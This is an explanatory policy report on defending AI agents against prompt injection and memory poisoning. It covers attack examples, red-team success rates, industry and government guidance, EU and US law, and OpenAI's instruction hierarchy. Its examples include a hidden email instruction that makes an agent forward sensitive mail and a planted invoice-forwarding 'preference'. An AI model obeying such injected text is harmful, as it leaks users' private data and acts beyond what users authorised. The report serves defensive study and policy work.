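# What AI model developers do, and are asked to do, to protect agents from prompt injection and memory poisoning

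## What prompt injection and memory poisoning are

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. Memory poisoning is a related attack that plants false or malicious content in the data such software stores, so that it affects later tasks. Both matter most for AI agents, which use a model to choose actions and carry them out with tools on a user's behalf. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US standards agency NIST that a manipulated agent takes a bad action rather than producing a bad answer as a chatbot would.

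### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The harness, the software around the model, carries out actions the model cannot perform on its own, such as opening a mailbox or sending a message. It passes the model a context, which is all the text and other input available to the model when it produces its next output. The context usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions of the developer or of the business running the agent, followed by the user's request and the record of earlier steps. When the model's output calls for a tool, such as an email account, a browser or a file system, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the harness retrieves in later sessions.

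Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives an example of how an attacker can get into this loop. An unknown sender writes to someone whose agent handles email. The message contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

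Suppose the user has asked only for a summary of new mail. The model first outputs a call to open the inbox. The harness runs the call and adds the new messages, including the stranger's, to the context, which now holds both the user's instructions and the attacker's. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it next outputs a call to search for sensitive mail, then a call to send it. Each step is an ordinary use of a tool that the user has granted, and the user may never see the text that caused it.

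### Where the email attack could have stopped

The model was the first defence against the attack. With suitable training, it could have treated the hidden text as part of the mail it was summarising and continued the summary. Such training makes failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Anthropic states that no model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs.

The harness could have intervened at several points, since every tool call passes through it. It can run a classifier, a separate detector that flags likely attacks, on incoming mail or on the model's proposed actions. It can also hold back a suspicious call and keep logs for a later investigation. Classifiers can fail in much the same way as models, because one tuned to a known attack pattern will miss others.

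Tool permissions work differently, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model decides. The Frontier Model Forum names three limits that would have reduced the danger: letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, narrowing its access to the inbox, and allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. With the last limit in place, the messages would not have reached the attacker even if the model had obeyed him completely. But such limits make an assistant less useful, because it can't read a stranger's enquiry or write to a new contact. The Forum leaves deployers, the organisations that build or run agents, to weigh that loss against the added security.

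The last safeguard is the user's approval. In Anthropic's applications, a user can set each action to run freely, require approval or never run. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Requiring approval for outgoing mail could have shown the user the attacker's address before any message was sent. But an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and people who face many approval requests in a row start approving them without checking.

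Each of the Forum's three limits removes one of the capabilities that the software developer Willison (2025) described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get text in front of it. Removing any one of them stops the theft in the email example. This rule concerns theft, however, and an injection can make an agent delete files without any external communication. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found data leaks of this kind, and wrote that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Such fixes do not protect users who connect tools from different suppliers themselves, because no single vendor controls the combination.

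### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The email attack is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the agent and can only put malicious content in something the agent will read, such as a message, a web page or a shared document. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious content into the system to override the instructions of whoever built it.

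*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by whose intent is violated. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful material. In a prompt injection, a third party turns the system against the intent of its user, for instance to steal private data or send unauthorised emails. Direct injection doesn't fit neatly into either category, and usage of the terms has never settled. Willison, who popularised the term prompt injection in 2022, uses it only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and counts a user's own attempts to trick the model as jailbreaking. He thinks the confusion is harmful because developers who take prompt injection for a way of embarrassing the model's maker will ignore it as somebody else's problem.

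An indirect injection can also come from a tool. Tools return their results straight into the model's context, so whoever controls a tool can put text there. Anthropic considers the risk greatest for tools that run on someone else's servers, because the operator can change them after the user has approved them. A changed tool can start returning manipulated results, and the agent has no way to tell. A tool installed on the user's own machine is less risky because it stays at a version the user can inspect. If the email agent's injection came from a compromised tool, a rule admitting only trusted senders would not stop it, though a rule on recipients still might.

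### Memory poisoning

An ordinary prompt injection is lost when the session ends, along with the rest of the context, but one saved to long-term memory can persist into later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides what agents store into facts about the user or the world, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can load and follow. It rates procedures as the higher-impact target because a stored procedure directly governs what the agent does.

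Material enters an agent's memory store in several ways. The agent may save something because an instruction tells it to, or because its system prompt contains a standing policy of keeping relevant information. The harness may summarize a long history when the context fills up. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In each case, the material may have originally come from a web page, an email or a tool result, so the agent can later treat a stranger's text as its own trusted knowledge. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

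*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the email attack that shows the difference memory makes. An email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the claim may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every future invoice, long after the email has left the context.

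The attacker therefore needs to write to memory successfully only once, whereas an ordinary injection must be in the context each time it is to work. But poisoning also requires the agent to save the content in a form that keeps the attacker's meaning, then retrieve it during a later task and act on it, without further help from the attacker. Memory systems vary widely in how easily this happens, though Yang and colleagues compared five and found none immune.

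Memory poisoning is harder to detect than a one-time injection. Anthropic writes that by the time the agent acts on a poisoned entry, "the relevant defenses were watching at the wrong moment". Scanners cleared the original input long ago, and the action now looks like normal reasoning from trusted context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) similarly notes that the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the harm starts from a normal read, and no single session's records contain evidence of both. The planted content may also be a false statement with no command in it, which a detector of suspicious instructions would miss. An agent can also poison its own memory by saving a mistaken inference and later treating it as settled.

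### Why there is no clean fix

Developers try to show the model which text is an instruction and which is data by labelling the system prompt, the user's words and the results of tools. But the labels and the text they mark all get "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as Willison puts it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of a passage more than its label.

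In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out the consequences of this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writing as David C, objected to equating the two attacks, as he often hears other security professionals do. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text in an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it as a command. Prompt injection looks similar. For example, a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV may get a recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview.

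Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but does not have the same remedy. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Programmers can enforce that difference with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never interprets a user's entry as an instruction. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C describes training a model to favour instructions over data, marking the data, and detecting attacks as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

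He proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore says the people who build with one should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should look for another use if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He commends the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, an email agent would have no access to privileged tools while it read mail from strangers.

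The argument concerns what happens inside the model, so it does not rule out separation outside it. A design called CaMeL turns the user's command into code in a restricted language, and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies as the code runs. The Frontier Model Forum credits CaMeL with deterministic guarantees, which do not depend on the model's judgement. David C cites it as an early example of mitigation by design. Neither CaMeL nor better training had solved prompt injection by mid-2026, when Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of the software-security organisation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem".

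### Measuring resistance

The usual measure of this risk is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used scenarios that pair a user's legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and counted an attack as successful when the agent completed the malicious task.

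Attack success rates depend heavily on who is attacking. In the January 2025 tests behind CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used during development. The model has long since been superseded, but the size of the gap between the two rates is still informative.

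An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For two defences that relied on wording in the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. The researchers assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, so their results show that these defences can be broken but are weaker evidence of the resources an attacker would need.

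Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. When CAISI repeated each of five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection when an attacker can send a hundred emails for free. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people in a later public contest made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on every model, although the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

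The standard figure misses the harm from memory poisoning entirely because it covers only the session in which the attack arrives. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude that session and measure the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. They separately measure the share of later tasks affected.

### What a model developer controls

The organisation that trains a model decides how to train it to handle conflicting instructions, which attacks to use in training and testing, and what to tell customers in its published documentation. If it also sells an agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, it writes the harness and sets the default permissions too. When another company builds the agent, that company chooses the system prompt, the harness, the tools and the rules for what goes into memory, and users then decide which accounts to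 connect. A developer that releases a model's parameters for download has even less control, because others can alter the model itself. None of these parties controls what strangers put in emails and web pages.

In the email example, a developer that supplies only the model can make it less likely to obey the hidden instruction, but cannot restrict whom the agent emails. The developer may not even know that the agent has a mailbox. Anthropic argues from cases like this that the damage from a successful injection depends more on the harness and the environment than on the model. As a model developer, Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, which moves part of the burden to its customers. The NCSC, which has no such interest, also prioritizes limiting the system's actions over trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

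## What model developers are asked and required to do

Expectations of model developers come from the companies' own statements, official recommendations and law. These sources differ in weight and in whom they address. Governments have written most of their advice for organisations that build or run agents, which may never have trained a model.

### How the industry divides the work

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, assigned roles to each party in a June 2026 brief. It says developers can anticipate how others are likely to deploy their models, assess the general risks and benefits, and work with other companies to make downstream safeguards possible. It also says developers have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection, memory poisoning and safeguards for tool use.

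Anticipating how a model will be deployed matters because agents differ. Some run code and connect to other services, some browse the open web, and others work inside a programmer's files. Outside companies also build their own agents with a model developer's software kit. A browsing agent routinely reads text written by strangers, so a developer that expects its model to browse can train and test it on hostile pages before release.

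The Forum gives the other parties these roles:

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Deployers | Run agents in sandboxes, grant the least access that the task needs, watch for unusual behaviour, check inputs and outputs, and keep audit logs where appropriate |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply components that developers and deployers can integrate; the Forum adds no security duty |
| Third parties, such as merchants and websites | May be able to detect how much authority an agent has |
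| Users | Choose what the agent is for and what it may reach, since the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant |

An auditor could check a deployer against the Forum's list item by item, but couldn't check a developer the same way, because the Forum sets no level of resistance that a model should reach and doesn't ask developers to publish their test results. It describes two practices inside the model, and attributes each only to "some developers". One is further training, including reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to treat security as a priority. The other is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions by source that determines which ones the model should follow when they conflict. The Forum offers no model-level practice for memory poisoning, which it discusses as a problem for the harness.

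The lack of a duty for tool and harness providers is odd, because the Forum itself describes the harness as a natural point for monitoring and enforcement and warns that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and inject instructions.

This division of labour owes much to Anthropic. In March 2026 the company had written to NIST that model developers "have work to do on robustness" to these attacks, and had then listed the same five practices for deployers, in the same order, as the Forum's brief. The Forum cites that letter elsewhere in its brief, so the match is weak evidence that the industry reached the same view independently.

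### Anthropic's case for looking beyond the model

Anthropic was replying to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which CAISI issued in January. CAISI asked about ways to make models more robust to prompt injection, restrictions on the surrounding system, and human approval of actions. It also asked what documentation model developers could give to companies that build on their models. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, counted more than 80 substantive replies.

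Anthropic's reply divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the harness, and the environment in which it runs. Anthropic writes that most security testing concentrates on the model. In its example, a model that falls for an injection does little harm in a tight sandbox with few tools, but the same mistake could be a disaster if the model has broad access to files and a store of passwords. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference in damage must come from the other layers.

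Anthropic also assumes that no model resists every attack, so a design that depends on the model behaving perfectly will eventually fail. It concludes that deployers should focus less on whether a model can be compromised and more on how much damage would follow. It recommends limiting that damage by running agents in sandboxes, giving them credentials that cover only the task at hand, and isolating each session's context and memory from other sessions.

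Anthropic treats the model as one part of the defense, writing that controls at different layers catch different failures and that its own products combine reinforcement learning, classifiers and permission dialogues. It also wants developers to build agents that manage risk as they work, by asking when they are unsure, showing a plan before acting, and pausing before an action that is hard to undo. On the hardest tasks, Claude stops to ask what the user means on 16.4% of turns, more than double its rate on the easiest ones. That figure comes from ordinary use, so it does not measure whether Claude would hesitate when an attacker's instruction looked perfectly clear.

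### How far that case holds

The comparison of two settings uses the same model in both, so it can only show that the setting matters. CAISI's public contest came close to comparing different models in one setting, and the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them, which suggests that the model matters too.

The expected harm to an agent's users is roughly the number of attacks it meets, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the average damage from each success. Anthropic's argument is about the average damage. The share that succeed depends heavily on the model, and a developer that halves it does so for every deployer. Attackers who can easily retry will offset some of that reduction, so it is worth limiting the damage as well as improving the model.

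Developers also can't restrict every agent's environment equally. Anthropic acknowledges that an assistant meant to handle any request "needs broader reach by design", and that its security then depends more on other layers. In a more open environment, it adds, more depends on asking the user to approve each action. But it also warns that people stop reading such requests when they see too many. Agents with the widest access therefore depend more than others on the model's own resistance to attacks.

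An agent can do harm without exceeding its limits. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reply from the search and agent company Perplexity, gives the example of an agent that buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. If an attacker caused that choice, no sandbox would have prevented it, because the user had authorised the agent to buy things. An agent could also mislead its user into making a bad decision somewhere the agent has no access.

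Anthropic also describes agents doing harm without exceeding their permissions, though no attacker was involved. In one example, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters that it is allowed to read. Anthropic cites this case to argue that NIST's definition of a security incident, which depends on a lack of lawful authority, leaves out harm by an authorised agent. Microsoft made a similar point, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the environment, since every document the agent used was inside the boundary.

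Keeping an agent's sessions separate would stop a poisoned memory entry from spreading, but people give agents long-term memory so that information passes from one session to the next. A deployer that wants long-term memory has to give up some of that separation.

The Frontier Model Forum also differs from Anthropic on which layers are reliable. Anthropic says the harness and the environment together determine how much damage is done. In its own reply to NIST, the Forum (2026) called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" and wrote that both the model and the harness present risks that conventional security methods were not designed for. Its June brief describes the failures of both as hard to predict, and relies only on the environment and tool permissions for firm limits when the model fails.

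### What only the model's developer can change

Li and colleagues explain that a deployer cannot fully make up for a weak model because the model has learned to associate the harness's labels with different degrees of authority, but its architecture does not enforce those differences.

Two tendencies make the problem worse. Models give more weight to recent text, and the text with the least authority often comes last. Training on human ratings also rewards models for being helpful and following the latest request. A deployer can arrange the context carefully and repeat its rules, but both tendencies come from how the developer built and trained the model.

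One line of research would change how a model represents text internally. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Li and colleagues describe work by Wu and co-authors that gives different embeddings to system instructions, user instructions, third-party data and the model's own output. Each token's embedding then indicates its source, so the model doesn't have to infer the source from a label some distance away. A company that only rents access to a model can't make this change.

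Li and colleagues report that newer models generally follow instruction hierarchies better than older ones, but most of the tests behind that finding use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to answer in capital letters or in another language. A model that passes these tests may still forward private mail to a stranger, so Li and colleagues call for tests on conflicts that matter for security.

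They nonetheless agree with Anthropic that training alone will not protect an agent. They want at least one layer of conventional code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces, such as a list of permitted tools, a cap on the rate of payments or deletions, or a check on the details of each tool call. They consider such controls the most mature defence in use, and they acknowledge that the other defences outside the model have limits.

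Agents read outside content constantly, so even a detector with a low rate of false alarms can flag many harmless messages. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless messages. Among a million messages there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 9,999 harmless messages, so about 99% of its alarms are false. Discarding everything it flags would make the agent much less useful, and asking the user about each flagged message would bring back the problem of users approving requests carelessly because they see so many.

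CaMeL, which separates a user's commands from untrusted data, has a different limit. Designs like it depend on knowing in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate. This is feasible for an agent that processes invoices, but Li and colleagues consider it an open problem for an assistant that takes any request.

The other replies mostly lean towards controls outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that respondents agreed in ranking indirect prompt injection as the top threat, and that Perplexity, the Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all called for a deterministic layer. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion, much as a model developer does. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, while Microsoft was among those who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than write a new one. Google had set out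 its broader position a year earlier in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025), which advocates combining traditional deterministic controls with defences that use a model's reasoning. This leaves work for both the developer and the deployer.

NIST published its own summary of the replies as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Respondents also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards. The report records the opinions of organisations that chose to respond, and it doesn't settle which layer deserves the most effort.

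### The question about documentation

In one question, NIST asked which documents or data from model developers would help those who build agents assess and manage security threats. It also asked whether the answer differed for open models, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered this question, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's index. NIST had left it off the list of questions that respondents with little time should answer first, which may partly explain the lack of answers. But of all the topics in the request, this was the one where developers had the most information that nobody else could provide. A deployer can measure its own sandbox, but it has little way of knowing which attacks a developer trained against or how often they still succeed.

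On a related problem, Anthropic wrote that deployers in regulated industries lack standard methods for judging how serious prompt injection is for their own uses. It asked the government to support better benchmarks and realistic test environments. It opposed mandatory technical designs, arguing that the technology is changing too fast and agents vary too much for any one requirement to fit. It accepted that regulators might, where appropriate, include expectations about measurement in their rules.

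Anthropic also advised NIST on where to direct its effort. It considers robustness training and classifiers fairly easy to evaluate in a standard way, and product-specific controls much harder to standardise from outside. This view is in some tension with its four-layer argument, because if the damage from an attack depends on what surrounds the model, a standard test of the model will measure only part of a deployer's risk.

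### What six national cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, joined the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in issuing guidance specifically on AI agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is not binding. It covers the design, development, deployment and operation of agents, and each part begins with a note on who should read it.

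Those notes address the parts on design and development mainly to "agentic AI developers", and the parts on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. The agencies do not treat the organisations that train models as a separate audience. An agentic AI developer could be OpenAI, which trains a model and sells an agent, or a small firm that pays to use another company's model. To identify a model developer's duties, readers have to sort the recommendations by who could carry them out.

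Several require control over training. The agencies recommend:

- training agents in simulated environments, where they can learn the consequences of actions without doing real harm;
- generating artificial attack examples that resemble real operating conditions, for use in adversarial training;
- choosing training cases about which the model is most uncertain, so as to find unexpected behaviour more efficiently;
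- building security constraints into the goals that training rewards, alongside performance.

A deployer could do these things itself only if it could train the model further, for example after downloading the model's parameters. Most deployers would have to ask their supplier to do them. The agencies suggest that operators consult this part of the guidance when choosing an agent.

The agencies also advise developers to structure the context with a clear instruction hierarchy. Whoever writes the harness can put the system prompt, the user's request and outside content in their proper places, but this has little effect unless the model's developer has trained the model to respect the hierarchy. The agencies do not state this condition in their guidance.

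Anyone with access to an agent can test it. The agencies want evaluations that start from realistic threats, continue throughout development, and cover different levels of autonomy and sets of tools. They suggest sampling several outputs for the same prompt to reveal the full range of an agent's behaviour. This matters because, as CAISI's repeated attacks showed, an agent that resists once may give way on a later try. The agencies also recommend red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and filters for injected instructions. They describe input controls such as these filters as only a partial remedy.

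Vendors and operators get longer and more concrete advice. They should widen an agent's access in stages, keep agents in separate enclaves that cannot alter the logs, issue credentials only when a sensitive action needs them, and require a person's approval where a mistake would be serious. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

The agencies and Anthropic disagree here about how much to rely on the model's judgement, though both accept some fixed rules. Anthropic argues that a model which stops to ask when it is uncertain can provide a more useful check than a fixed rule that interrupts everyone. The agencies' rule is safer against prompt injection, because an agent that has accepted an attacker's instruction may see no reason to ask. But it also produces more of the interruptions that users learn to ignore. Anthropic keeps approval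 of individual actions as a backstop.

The agencies say little about memory. They list it among the components that create more opportunities for attack, and they want operators to monitor how an agent uses it. They make no separate recommendation on what an agent may store, how to record where an entry came from, or how a developer should train a model to treat its own notes.

The agencies are much more cautious than the companies. They write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with giving an assistant free access to a private mailbox. The agencies were writing largely for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a failure is more damaging than it would be for most customers. Anthropic warns in its letter that excessive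 restriction would forfeit much of the economic benefit of agents. Neither side offers an estimate of the losses from attacks that could be compared with the gains.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems that companies build with them. The Act calls a model's developer its "provider" and a company that builds a product on the model a "downstream provider". Four of the Act's articles are relevant to attacks against agents.

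| Provision | Who has the duty | Main content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk | Information for downstream providers | August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents, cybersecurity | August 2025 |
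| Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Written agreements on information, technical access and assistance | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. The duties now start in December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or education, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

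#### Duties that apply now

Article 53 comes closest to answering NIST's question about documentation. A model's provider must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, how it interacts with outside software, the form and maximum size of its inputs, and the origin of its training data.

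That list does not include the results of testing a model against attacks. A deployer could argue that a tendency to obey injected instructions is a limitation it needs to understand, and the general wording of Article 53 supports this. But the developer could answer that it has supplied every item in the Annex.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, which are risks from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An injection that worked against an agent with millions of users might qualify, but the theft of one person's email would not.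 Under the article, the provider judges first whether a risk is systemic, and then the European Commission's AI Office does.

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 covers the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. It mainly concerns protecting the model from theft, leaks and unauthorised access, not protecting a user whose agent has read a hostile web page. The accompanying recital also mentions the circumvention of safety measures, a phrase that fits jailbreaking better than indirect injection.

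The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with both articles. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further information needed to integrate the model, normally within 14 days. A deployer can use these requests to ask about prompt injection, even though Annex XII leaves it out.

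The Code's chapter on safety and security focuses on other risks. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. In all four, the model endangers others, whereas an injected agent mainly endangers its own user. Signatories must also make their safeguards robust under adversarial pressure, and the Code's examples of this are jailbreaking and attacks through further training. The Act itself never uses the term "prompt injection".

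#### Duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed

The EU AI Act describes the problem best in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This covers an attacker who hides instructions in a document. The article also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including inputs designed to make a model err and the poisoning of training data. Memory poisoning is not on the list, because it corrupts what an agent stores after training, but the general duty is broad enough to cover it.

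Whether Article 15 covers an agent depends on what the agent is for. In David C's example, a candidate fools a recruiter's screening system with an instruction hidden in a CV. Article 15 would cover that system because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It normally would not cover a personal email assistant, even though an attack on one could expose far more private information.

The duty also falls on the provider of the finished system, so a developer that sells only the model has no direct obligation under Article 15. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The maker of a CV screener could use this requirement to ask a developer for the results of injection tests. An exemption for free and open-source components expressly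 excludes general-purpose models, so publishing a model's parameters doesn't by itself exempt the developer from the written agreement.

EU law currently requires developers to document their models and to test the largest ones for systemic risks. Article 15 does not yet require anyone to make a particular agent resistant to hostile content.

### What US law requires

No US federal statute imposes a comparable duty on model developers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company that exaggerated its model's resistance to attack would face legal risk. This authority constrains developers' advertising more than their training methods.

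California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The framework requirement covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. Prompt injection could conceivably contribute to such an event, but the data thefts that researchers usually demonstrate are far below the threshold.

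Voluntary standards may also acquire legal force through negligence law. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that a published NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and that government purchasers and insurers will adopt it too. Ignoring the standard would then be costly for a company. This is a prediction, and they cite no court ruling on agents to support it.

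It also depends on NIST producing a standard specific enough to apply. In November 2026 NIST issued a draft by Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which defines terms for attacks on AI systems and describes ways to mitigate them. NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. Shared terms would help a court describe what went wrong with an agent, but the court would still need a measure of how much resistance to attack a careful developer should have achieved.

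## OpenAI: training models to rank instructions by source

The instruction hierarchy that the Frontier Model Forum and the six cyber agencies describe began as a research proposal at OpenAI. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that prompt injection, jailbreaks and the theft of system prompts all work because models often gave untrusted text the same priority as the system prompt. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems limit this danger by giving programs different levels of privilege, and they proposed training models to use similar levels.

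### The 2024 ranking

The paper ranks text by its source. The system message, which the company building the application writes, has the highest privilege. The user's messages come next, then the model's own earlier outputs, and finally whatever tools return.

Wallace and colleagues say a model should still follow lower-level instructions that are aligned, meaning that they share the goals and rules of the instructions above them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks it to. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes the higher-level ones, as when the customer tells the chatbot to sell him a car for a dollar, or if it has nothing to do with them. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can, and refuse only if it has no other way to proceed.

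Suppose a user asks a chatbot with a search tool whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game last night. The search returns two results. One contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger, and the other gives the score, 121–105. Both results have the lowest rank, so the model should check whether the instruction fits the system message and the user's request. It fits neither, so it is misaligned. The model can answer the question without following it, so it should ignore it and report that the 76ers won.

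If the page had instead contained "click here" beside a link to the score, the instruction would have been aligned, because following it would help answer the question. Under this ranking, a command is aligned if it serves the people ranked above its source, as many commands on web pages do.

### How OpenAI made the training examples

Wallace and colleagues used other models to write much of the training data. For aligned instructions, they started with a request that had several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. A model split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", and the researchers placed these pieces at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the target model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

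OpenAI trained the model to respond to misaligned instructions as if it had never seen the lower-level text containing them. In tasks such as translation or summarising, it counted every instruction in the input as misaligned, because the model should translate or summarise a command rather than obey it. To get correct answers, OpenAI warned a model not to follow instructions in the text and discarded the cases in which it obeyed them anyway. It then trained the target model on the remaining answers without the warning.

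For web searches, the researchers took existing examples of a model browsing and had an attacking model insert instructions into the search results. They trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded it for confusing the model under attack. The correct answer was always the one from before the attacker changed anything.

This training was cruder than the theory behind it. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page as misaligned, so the model never practised following a useful one, such as the link to the score. They acknowledged that this could be refined.

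### Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and compared it with a version trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%, and the two versions were about equal in general ability. Training also worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message.

Wallace and colleagues left some attacks out of the training data to test whether the model had learned a general rule. These included jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than a browser. The model's resistance to these attacks rose too, by up to 34%.

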